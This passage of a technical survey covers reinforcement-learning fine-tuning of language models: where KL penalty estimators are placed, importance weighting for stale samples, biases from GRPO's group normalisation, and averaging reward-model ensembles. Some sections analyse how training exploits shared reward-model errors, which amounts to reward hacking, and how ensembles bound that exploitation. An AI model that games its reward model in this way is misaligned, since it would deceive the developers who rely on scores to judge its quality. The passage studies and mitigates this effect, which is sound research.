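Earlier tokens drop out because choosing a token cannot affect the ones before it. Putting k1 in the reward gives this weight automatically, since reinforcement learning already credits a token with the rewards that come after it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for a family of penalties. For k3, the correct weight is −log r for the current token plus k3 for each later token.

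Liu and colleagues proved that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same expected gradient, but their proof treats the whole answer as one action, with r the ratio of whole-answer probabilities. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately gives the right gradient for each next-token distribution but omits the effects on later tokens. Tang and Munos point out that the average gradient of the token-level k3 loss is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers, because its contexts come from the policy while its weights belong to a divergence whose contexts should come from the reference.

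### Samples from an older policy

So far we have assumed that the current policy produced all the samples. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) explains why this is rarely true when developers train agents. An episode can last minutes and end at an unpredictable time, so the machines that generate answers keep using an old checkpoint while training continues. The software that generates text also assigns slightly different probabilities than the training software does, even when both use the same parameters.

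Stale samples make every placement of the penalty inexact, and they make the k1 loss harmful instead of just useless. This loss gives every sampled answer a weight of 1, which pushes down that answer's probability. With fresh samples these pushes cancel on average, but with stale ones they move the policy away from the answers the old policy gave often. If the old policy still matched the reference, with 20% long answers, and the current policy gives 50%, the average gradient is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3. Because this gradient is negative, training raises the share of long answers even further.

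The standard remedy is importance weighting. Let w be the current policy's probability of a sample divided by the old policy's. Multiplying by w turns an average over old samples into an average over the current policy. If the program also differentiates w, whose gradient is w × ∇log p, something convenient happens:

∇(w × k3) = w × k3 × ∇log p + w × (1 − r) × ∇log p = w × (−log r) × ∇log p.

The weight w corrects for the stale samples and restores the missing half of the gradient. It restores that half even when the two policies are identical, because w then equals 1 but its gradient is not zero.

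When the KL penalty is part of the reward, PPO's usual importance ratio applies to it along with the rest of the reward. A separate penalty in the loss needs its own importance ratio, and Liu and colleagues found that implementations commonly leave it out. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same omission in GRPO and derives the weighting that each version of the penalty requires.

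Weighting each token by its own ratio corrects the choice of that token but not the text before it, which also came from the old policy. Correcting for both requires weighting by the product of all the ratios so far. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000; if every ratio is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. Shah and colleagues note that this variance makes whole-answer weights hard to use for long answers, so programs leave some bias uncorrected.

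Two other approaches avoid importance weights. One, from earlier work cited by Tang and Munos, penalises the squared log-ratio of whole answers, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged whichever policy supplied the samples. At that optimum, reward − beta × log(policy probability / reference probability) is the same for every answer. With that constant as the baseline, each answer contributes zero gradient, so it does not matter which answers were sampled. Before training reaches the optimum, the penalty's gradient still differs from that of the KL divergence, which is why Liu and colleagues and Yao and colleagues describe k2 on stale samples as biased.

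Zhang instead measures the penalty from the policy that generated the samples. Each update is then a regression on log-ratios, which needs only one answer per prompt and has no weights that can become very large. But this penalty only limits the size of each step. It doesn't tie the policy to a fixed starting model, so over many small steps the policy could move as far as the rewards push it, including towards a reward model's errors.

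### Experiments with verifiable rewards

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with a program checking the final answers. For each problem, they sampled five answers of up to 1,024 tokens from the current policy. They tried betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The baseline for each answer was the average reward of the other four. They then repeated the comparison with asynchronous training, in which samples came from policies up to 20 steps old.

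| Placement | Fresh samples | Asynchronous training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | Stable, highest test accuracy | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, lower test accuracy | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable in many runs | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every beta | Unstable |

With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at most beta values for Llama and at some for Qwen. The stable runs looked like training with no penalty, as expected, because the k1 term's gradient is zero on average.

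At a beta of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by an average of 6.21% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. These gains are relative, so 19.06% could mean a rise from 50% to about 60%. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in science (3.65%). Using k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, was better for both models, but the results do not show that it generally helps most outside the training domain.

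k1 in the reward differs from k3 in the loss in two respects, since it has the correct weight for each token and also includes the effects on later tokens. An additional experiment helps to separate the choice of estimator from the choice of gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at a beta of 0.1 with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient in either case. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, and k3 in both places had the best results outside mathematics. The problem with the k3 loss is therefore the missing half of the gradient and not k3 itself.

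Policies trained with the same beta may still move different distances from the reference, however. A developer who used the k3 loss would tune beta for it, so a fairer test would compare policies that had moved equally far. Tang and Munos made this comparison by plotting training reward against KL divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH. They found that k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient followed about the same curve. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They measured reward on the training problems, while Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on separate tests, so both results can be right.

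The difference was large when the policy started far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence, with no reward. Training with the k3 loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full gradient, which includes effects on later tokens, reduced it faster. Because the divergence was both the objective and the measure of success, this is the most direct evidence that the gradient error matters, although imitation differs from preference training.

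Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with fresh samples and a beta of 0.5, which is much larger than usual. With k1 in the loss, training was nearly indistinguishable from training with no penalty. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with k3, and rewards varied less. Both k2 and k3 kept rewards well below those of the run with no penalty, so the experiment shows that k2 restrains the policy more than k3 does, but not that it produces a better model.

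It is less clear whether these tasks need a penalty at all. In the runs by Shah and colleagues, smaller betas gave higher accuracy, and Qwen3-4B did best with no penalty on a code-reasoning task with fresh samples. In asynchronous training, however, runs without a penalty were unstable. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized them, even though neither has an exact gradient in that setting. All of these experiments used a program to check answers. With a learned reward model, the penalty also has to limit exploitation of the reward model's frozen errors, and none of these experiments measured that.

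### When the recommended placement fails

Yao and colleagues also put k1 in the reward, and training collapsed with all three models they tried: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The baseline probably explains the difference. They used GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, whereas the leave-one-out baseline that Shah and colleagues used for fresh samples does not. This division rescales both the penalty and the reward by a factor that differs for each prompt.

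The effect is most extreme when every answer in a group is correct, because the rewards then differ only by their penalties. At the beta of 0.01 that Yao and colleagues used for their own method, two answers whose log-ratios differ by 1 differ in reward by 0.01, but the division scales these differences up to the size of the usual gap between right and wrong answers. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that the division makes the objective nonlinear in the success rate, so reward and penalty no longer combine by simple subtraction.

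Their method, FRPO, calculates the advantage from the verifier's rewards alone, then subtracts the penalty for the current and later tokens. The next table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and test | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
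| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |

FRPO clearly did better than the ordinary loss with the largest model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary loss did better on AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, and had higher average accuracy per attempt on all six tests. Including the effects on later tokens gives the right gradient, but it also adds the noise of all the later log-ratios to each token's weight. These results do not show that the benefit of the right gradient always outweighs the added noise.

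Diffusion language models cause a different failure. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three estimators as losses on whole answers.

In the paper's experiments, the k1 estimate fell sharply below zero and its gradients grew out of control, while k3 produced gradient spikes and k2 stayed stable. A true KL divergence cannot be negative, so either the samples were stale or the model's likelihood estimates were off. These models can only estimate log r, and k3 uses r, which is computed by exponentiating that estimate. Noise in the estimate therefore makes r too high on average, and this Jensen gap adds to the gradient error.

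### Current practice and remaining disagreements

Developers have begun to correct the penalty in different ways. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes multiplying k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the old policy's, which makes its gradient unbiased. According to the report, the uncorrected version was worst for tokens that the current policy is much less likely to produce than the reference, because their gradient weight, 1 − r, is large and negative. DeepSeek's developers also discard some poorly rewarded answers if the policy has changed too much since it generated them.

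The training library verl offers an estimator that Yao and colleagues call k3+. It reports the value of k3 but backpropagates the gradient of k2, so both the logged value and the token-level gradient are right. Liu and colleagues note that ProRL, a method for long training runs, uses k2 in the loss and periodically resets the reference. They also describe a penalty from MiniMax-01 whose weight stays between −1 and 1, for developers who care more about stability than about an exact KL gradient.

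Programs can also avoid sampling at each token by summing over the whole vocabulary, which gives the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions. Differentiating that sum gives the correct gradient for that token, but still ignores later tokens. To save memory, a program can keep the most likely tokens and merge the rest into one group. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also develops this approach. Zhang proved that merging underestimates the divergence by exactly the divergence within the merged group.

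Researchers agree on the algebra but disagree about whether k3 is a legitimate penalty. Tang and Munos call the k3 loss a bug, because its restraint on the policy comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which Schulman added only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the restraint by the same constant, so a constant of zero removes the restraint. Zhang and colleagues consider k3 a legitimate penalty that becomes correct with the right weighting. They treat it as the KL divergence generalised to quantities that need not sum to 1. Their full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a GRPO variant, on competition mathematics. It also changed how updates are clipped and how often the reference is replaced, so the corrected penalty may account for only part of the gain.

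Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward as the default, but the collapses under GRPO's normalisation show that this is unsafe unless the developer checks how the advantages are calculated. Liu and colleagues accept that the k3 loss's weaker pull on favoured tokens may sometimes be useful late in training. A developer can deliberately choose the k3 loss for this reason, but beta then loses its usual meaning, and the formula for the optimal policy no longer predicts how far a given reward error will move the model.

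## Averages and spreads taken from small groups of answers

For each prompt, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of G answers, often 8 or 16, scores them, and calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

This formula can distort training in three ways. Each answer's reward counts towards its own baseline, groups whose answers all get the same reward drop out, and the standard deviation in the denominator is estimated from only a few answers. Except in the last two parts of this section, the examples use rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

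### An answer's share in its own baseline

The group mean is not independent of the answer it is subtracted from, as an unbiased baseline must be, because each answer contributes 1/G of it. The leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) avoids this by averaging only the other G − 1 rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how the two are related in any group:

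reward − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (reward − mean of the other answers).

With eight answers, subtracting the group mean therefore gives 7/8 of the unbiased advantage on both hard and easy prompts. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this shrinkage. It matters a little if the loss includes a KL penalty that isn't scaled down too, because the penalty then has 8/7 as much weight relative to the reward. It would also matter if a developer used different group sizes for different prompts, because the factor is 1/2 for groups of two and 15/16 for groups of 16.

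### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of G answers to a prompt with success rate p. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded success rates on 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards uniform groups and samples more to fill the batch.

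The groups that remain give a misleading picture of the success rate. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer. The other 57% contain all the right answers, so their average baseline is 0.1/0.57, or about 0.18. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, derive the general formula:

average baseline in mixed groups = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

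In groups with both right and wrong answers, the baseline is on average too high for prompts with a success rate below 50% and too low for those above. If the success rate is below 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group, the baseline is too high in every such group, because a single right answer brings it to 1/G. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones.

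*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without division by the spread, the expected gradient is exactly (G − 1)/G times the true one, whatever the success rate. Both this result and the seemingly opposite one from Yang and colleagues are correct, because theirs averages over mixed groups only and this one averages over all groups. The table shows both averages for groups of eight.

| Success rate | Answer | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
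| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | right | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10% | wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| 90% | right | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 90% | wrong | −0.90 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

On the hard prompt, wrong answers get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in uniform groups, and the two errors cancel. Right answers to a hard prompt almost never fall in a uniform group, so dropping those groups hardly affects them. Their 0.79 is 7/8 of 0.90, the same shrinkage as everywhere else.

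Discarding uniform groups therefore biases training only if the developer replaces them in a way that favours some prompts. If the developer fills the gaps with new prompts drawn at random, a hard prompt supplies fewer groups to the batch, but each group produces a larger update on average, so the prompt's total contribution relative to other prompts stays the same. If the developer instead resamples the same prompt until it yields a mixed group, that prompt's weight rises by a factor of 1.76 at a success rate of 10% and about 13 at 1%. Replacement also takes a lot of extra computation. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) calculates that getting one mixed group of eight takes 1.76 times as many answers at a success rate of 10% or 90%.

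*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) points out that discarding groups also changes the mixture of tasks in the batch, since the surviving groups come mostly from tasks of intermediate difficulty. Its training logs did not identify the discarded groups, so the mixture is unknown. But those groups would have added nothing to the reward gradient, so discarding them need not change the gradient's average direction. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the more serious concern that a model never learns to solve hard prompts if filtering systematically removes them. A group is often uniform because it has too few samples, not because the problem is impossible. A developer who permanently removed every prompt after one all-wrong group of eight would lose 43% of the prompts that the policy solves 10% of the time.

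Yang and colleagues looked for the underestimate in real data from Qwen3-4B-Base. From each of two mathematics datasets, they chose 50 problems on which exactly one of eight answers was right, then sampled 128 answers to each problem. The baseline of 1/8 had been too high on 24 problems from one dataset and 15 from the other, where fewer than 16 of the 128 answers were right. It was accurate or too low on the remaining 26 and 35. This does not contradict the formula, which assumes a fixed true difficulty, because these problems were chosen by their results. But it gives little reason to think that a lone right answer usually gets too little credit.

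### How dividing by the spread reweights prompts

When k of the G answers are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, and the advantages become

right answer: √((G − k)/k)

wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k)).

When only one answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. In an evenly split group, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

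The 3.87 makes the lone success look more influential than it is, since only one answer in the group has that value. Bay and Yearick proved that the whole group's update is the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers, multiplied by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is the standard deviation squared. The multiplier for a group with one right answer in 16 is therefore 48% of that for an evenly split group under GRPO, and 23% under Dr. GRPO.

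Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, proved a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. If an answer's advantage depends only on its own reward and on how many of the other answers are right, then the expected gradient for a prompt is the gradient of its success rate multiplied by a factor that depends only on that rate. As long as the factor is positive, the choice of advantage formula changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of its expected gradient.

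For very large groups, GRPO's factor is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. The weights below are relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate, and without division they would all be 1.

| Success rate | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
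| 10% or 90% | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 5% or 95% | 2.29 | 1.33 |
| 1% or 99% | 5.03 | 1.41 |

Dividing by the spread favours very hard and very easy prompts equally. The effect is much weaker in small groups because of a Jensen gap. The standard deviation is a concave function of the group's success rate, so its average is too low, and the shortfall is greatest near 0% and 100%. According to Bay and Yearick, a group of eight answers produces 93% of the large-group gradient at a success rate of 50%, but only 54% at 5%. Reaching 95% of that gradient takes 11 answers at a success rate of 50% and 69 at 5%.

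Yang and colleagues found the same shortfall in the advantages of individual answers. At a success rate of 10%, dividing by the true spread would give a right answer an advantage of 3, but in groups of eight it gets 2.09 on average. Counting the uniform groups does not remove this shortfall. Whether it is a bias against hard prompts depends on the objective. GRPO gives hard prompts less weight than the arcsine function requires, but more than is needed to maximise the average success rate.

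Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain average. A policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would be optimal under all of them, so the weights matter only when prompts compete for limited capacity or training time. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, the division raises the share of the gradient going to very hard and very easy problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) instead defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to the local curvature of each prompt's objective. Its analysis covers a simplified policy with fixed features.

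### Right answers reached by guessing

In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) warn that rare right answers may be lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and the verifier cannot distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning. A lone lucky guess in a group of 16 would get the full advantage of 3.87. Guessing can also work on questions without listed options. In the MATH training set, 56% of the problems have short numerical or categorical answers, and always answering "2" would get 2.7% of the whole set right.

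If all 16 answers are guesses among four options, exactly one is right only about 5% of the time, so an advantage of 3.87 is rare. Typically four are right, and each of those gets an advantage of 1.73. By Davis and Recht's theorem, training on a prompt still pushes toward a higher success rate on average, so if guessing succeeds less often than the policy's answers overall, the penalties for unlucky guesses outweigh the rewards for lucky ones. Dividing by the spread makes occasional updates larger and noisier, but it does not favor guessing over reasoning that succeeds more often.

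Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance to stop training from rewarding luck. It gives every right answer the same advantage c and every wrong one −c × (number right / number wrong). This removes the advantage of 3.87 that a lone right answer in a group of 16 gets from dividing by the group's standard deviation. But it also shifts learning towards easy prompts, because a group's update is now proportional to its share of right answers. With groups of 16, a prompt with a 90% success rate gets about seven times the weight of one with a 10% success rate.

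Two Qwen2.5 models were trained on MATH with groups of 16 answers. The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, and the set of eight differed between the models.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 42.80 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 34.75 | 43.05 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 42.51 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 42.60 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 43.78 |

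RLOO and Dr. GRPO have the same advantages apart from the factor of 15/16, yet their scores differ by about half a point in both columns. Differences of that size probably reflect chance or other implementation details, such as Dr. GRPO's change to how answer length affects the loss. By that standard, removing the division did not clearly help or harm mathematical accuracy, and SignBalance's lead over DAPO at the smaller size is too small to be meaningful.

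SignBalance's lead over GRPO is larger, and at 0.5 billion parameters it came mainly from tests with few possible answers, as Wang and colleagues predicted. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT-Math and from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA, another multiple-choice test. Every SAT-Math score they report is a multiple of 1/64, so that gain may be four questions. On MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%, though the larger model showed no such loss.

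### Adaptive weights for hard prompts

Yang and colleagues use a method called HA-DW to correct the bias they describe. It keeps a running average of the policy's success rate across batches and compares each group's success rate with that average. If a group does worse than the average by M, the method multiplies the advantages of right answers by λe^M and those of wrong answers by λe^(−M). On easier prompts, the two factors are swapped. When one answer in eight is right and the running average is 50%, M is 0.375. With λ = 1.3, the method multiplies the right answer's advantage by 1.89 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.89.

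With Qwen3-4B-Base and groups of eight answers, HA-DW raised GRPO's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. Over five runs of each method, the gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 1.4 to 3.2 points, with p below 0.01 for each. HA-DW also made answers longer, but it still led by 1.5 points when both methods had the same total token budget.

HA-DW's gains are well replicated, but they probably don't come from removing the bias in mixed groups. Doubling the group size to 16 lowers the average baseline at a 10% success rate from 0.18 to 0.12, close to the correct 0.10, yet it raised ordinary GRPO's average score by only about half a point. Yang and colleagues also list filtering as turned off, so uniform groups stayed in the batch and contributed zero advantages. If the running average is treated as fixed, HA-DW is another formula of the kind that Davis and Recht analysed,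 and on average it reweights prompts. With the scale λ set to 1, the average score was 47.4%, so part of the gain over GRPO came from making every advantage larger.

Putting more weight on rare successes also puts more weight on the verifier's mistakes. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards on some hard prompts during training, GRPO's average fell by 3.0 points and HA-DW's by 4.6, which cut HA-DW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.6.

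### Overconfident forecasts

The harm from dividing by the spread is clearest when the outcome itself is random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast the probability of an event. They rewarded each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome, and scored every forecast in a group against the same outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

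Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the policy forecasts either 75% or 85%, equally often. The 85% forecast gets a reward 0.125 higher than the 75% forecast when the event happens and 0.511 lower when it does not, so on average the 75% forecast is ahead by 0.002. But the standard deviation of the rewards is about four times larger when the event does not happen. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the difference between the forecasts 2 in an evenly split group, whatever the outcome. The 85% forecast is then ahead by an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

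Dividing by the group's spread removes the heavy penalty for being confident and wrong, so the more frequent outcome determines which forecast training favours. Forecasts for any event more likely than not then drift towards certainty. The noise is drawn afresh each time and would be harmless if the gradient stayed linear in the reward.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions. GRPO pushed forecasts to the lowest available value for events with a true probability below 50% and to the highest for the rest. Using four answers per prompt, they then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

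| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing one operation fixed the overconfidence in both settings without reducing accuracy, which is much stronger evidence than the small differences on mathematics benchmarks. A developer who measured only GRPO's accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

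### Partial credit for wrong answers

When rewards are graded, subtracting the group mean can also give a wrong answer a positive advantage. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. In a group with an average of −1.125, a wrong verdict worth −1 gets an advantage of +0.125 before any division by the group's spread. In one batch from early in training, 18% of the answers were failures with a positive advantage.

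This is not an estimation error if the sizes of the rewards are meaningful, since a policy that fails mildly does earn more than one that fails badly. It becomes a problem when the scale is arbitrary and only correctness matters. CoRPO therefore never lets the baseline fall below a threshold, here zero, so no failed answer gets a positive advantage. But on a prompt where the group mean is always negative, the baseline is always zero, and a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Training then still favours mild failures over severe ones on average, even though it penalises every failure.

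CoRPO was less accurate than GRPO on the subject used for training and more accurate on the other. After training on coding problems, CoRPO's average accuracy was 65.5% on coding and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 67.1% and 60.2% for GRPO. After training on mathematics, CoRPO was 1.5 points worse on mathematics and only 0.2 points better on coding.

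## Averaging several reward models

A reward model's errors are fixed once it is trained, so sampling more answers does not remove them. Developers can instead train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores for each answer. Averaging partly cancels mistakes that differ between the models, but training can still exploit the mistakes they all share, just as it exploits the errors of a single reward model.

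### Which quantity to average

Suppose one reward model scores an answer 4 points above another, and a second reward model scores the two answers equally. Averaging the gaps gives 2, which the logistic function converts to a preference probability of 0.88. Converting each gap first gives 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74, equivalent to a gap of 1.05. The results differ because the logistic function flattens as the gap grows above 0.

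Averaging the exponentials that weight answers under a KL penalty has the opposite effect. At a beta of 1, e⁴ and e⁰ average 27.8, so the two models together act like one with a gap of 3.3, which is again the optimistic effective reward.

Whether to average the probabilities or the gaps depends on why the models differ. If each model represents half of the judges, 74% of all judges would prefer the first answer, so averaging the probabilities is correct. If both models estimate the same true gap with errors that average zero, the average gap is unbiased, so developers should average the gaps before applying any curved function. Most ensembles in preference training are meant to fit the second case, because their members learn from the same comparisons and differ only in their random starting points or samples of the data.

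### How much averaging reduces the error

Let each of J members have an error with variance v, and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the summed errors contains J variances of v and J(J − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by J² gives

variance of the mean error = v × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

With five members, the variance falls to 0.2v if there is no correlation, but only to 0.6v if the correlation is 0.5. As J grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρ, so the variance never drops below ρv. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand members would leave about half the original variance, and five already achieve most of the possible reduction.

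The next table uses the earlier best-of-16 example, where true rewards and a single model's errors each had a variance of 1. On average, the best of the 16 answers has a true reward of 1.77.

| Reward models | Error variance | Winner's true reward | Overstatement of its score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
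| Five, uncorrelated | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 |

Averaging reduces the overstatement more than it improves the choice. Averaging five correlated models cuts the overstatement by 0.41 but raises the winner's true reward by only 0.15.

The reduction in variance can matter more under a weak KL penalty, where the variance appears in an exponent. At a beta of 0.1, an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 multiplies an answer's average weight by 90. Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors would reduce that factor to 2.5, or only to 15 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

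*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the true reward of its optimal policy approaches that of a policy trained on the members' expected score. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of reward models. The ensemble therefore leads to the right policy if the expected score is the true reward, but if the members share a bias, it leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased reward.

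The theorem guarantees little for small ensembles, because the constant in its rate can be as large as exp(2 × largest score / beta) / beta. With scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, that is about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

### Why agreement does not rule out shared errors

Each member's error can be split into a common-mode error c, which is the same for all members, and an individual error u. If these are independent,

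variance of the mean error = variance of c + variance of u / J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × variance of u,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Take five members with a total error variance of 1 each. If 0.9 of it is common, the mean has an error variance of 0.92 and the disagreement is 0.08. If only 0.1 is common, the mean has an error variance of 0.28 and the disagreement is 0.72. The members of the less accurate ensemble agree more closely. (If the common part stayed the same and only the individual part grew, disagreement and error would rise together.)

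Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the common part. Take any function h of the answers that averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Then every member's score satisfies

score = true reward + error = (true reward + h) + (error − h).

An ensemble's scores would be the same if the true reward were higher by some amount h and every member's error were lower by h. Any statistic calculated from the scores, including the members' disagreement, would also be the same, even though the error they share would differ by h. For example, if all five members score a long answer 2 points above a short one, the long answer may be 2 points better, or the answers may be equally good and every member may overrate length. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as expert labels or a verifier, or an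 assumption about how the errors arise.

Outside evidence has errors too. Researchers often use a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in's error is independent of the ensemble's error and has variance a, the estimated variance of the ensemble's error is too high by a, and the excess looks like common-mode error.

Afrin and Shihab correct this with two stand-ins whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They measure the ensemble's apparent error against each stand-in and average the product of the two measurements, which cancels the stand-ins' noise. In a simulation, this recovered a true variance of 0.625 to within 0.002. Suitable stand-ins are harder to find in practice. Scores from two reward models of different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the scores were not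 measuring the same quality.

### How much error best-of-n can still exploit

Afrin and Shihab also limit how far best-of-n can overstate the winner's reward, assuming that the tails of the mean error z are no heavier than Gaussian. For any positive number λ, that assumption bounds the average of exp(λz) by exp(λ² × variance / 2). Because the exponential is convex,

exp(λ × E[largest z]) ≤ E[exp(λ × largest z)] ≤ n × exp(λ² × variance / 2).

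The last step holds because the largest of n positive terms is no bigger than their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2 × variance of the mean error × log n).

An error that adds the same amount to every answer's score on a prompt would increase the overstatement further but would not change which answer is chosen. The expected loss in true reward, compared with choosing the answer with the highest true reward among the n, is at most twice this bound. The chosen answer scores at least as high as that best answer, so the loss cannot exceed the difference between their errors.

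At n = 16, the bound is 2.35 for the single model in the table and 1.82 for five models with a correlation of 0.5. Both are roughly twice the actual overstatement. The bound depends on the variance multiplied by log n, so a developer who samples more answers because they have an ensemble loses its protection. The five-model ensemble has the same bound at n = 100 as the single model has at n = 16. The bound does not apply when errors are heavy-tailed.

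### Tests by Afrin and Shihab

In 120 simulated combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, with 50,000 prompts each, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound and the average loss in true reward at most 12% of its bound. The simulated errors were Gaussian, so these runs check the mathematics and the code but not whether the assumptions fit real reward models.

Afrin and Shihab then scored answers from two small language models with up to four public reward models, using a separate Llama-based reward model as a stand-in for true reward. At n = 32, averaging four reward models instead of one lowered the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for SmolLM2's answers and from 1.27 to 0.69 for Qwen's. The loss compared with the best answer fell less, as in the Gaussian example, from 1.80 to 1.62 for SmolLM2 and from 1.72 to 1.45 for Qwen. The four reward models' errors were correlated,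 so averaging them reduced the variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would have.

Except for pairs, those comparisons used only one ensemble of each size for each set of answers, so a particular reward model could have caused the difference. A later test avoided this problem by trying all 31 combinations of five reward models on GSM8K, where the true reward comes from an exact check of the final answer. All five together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

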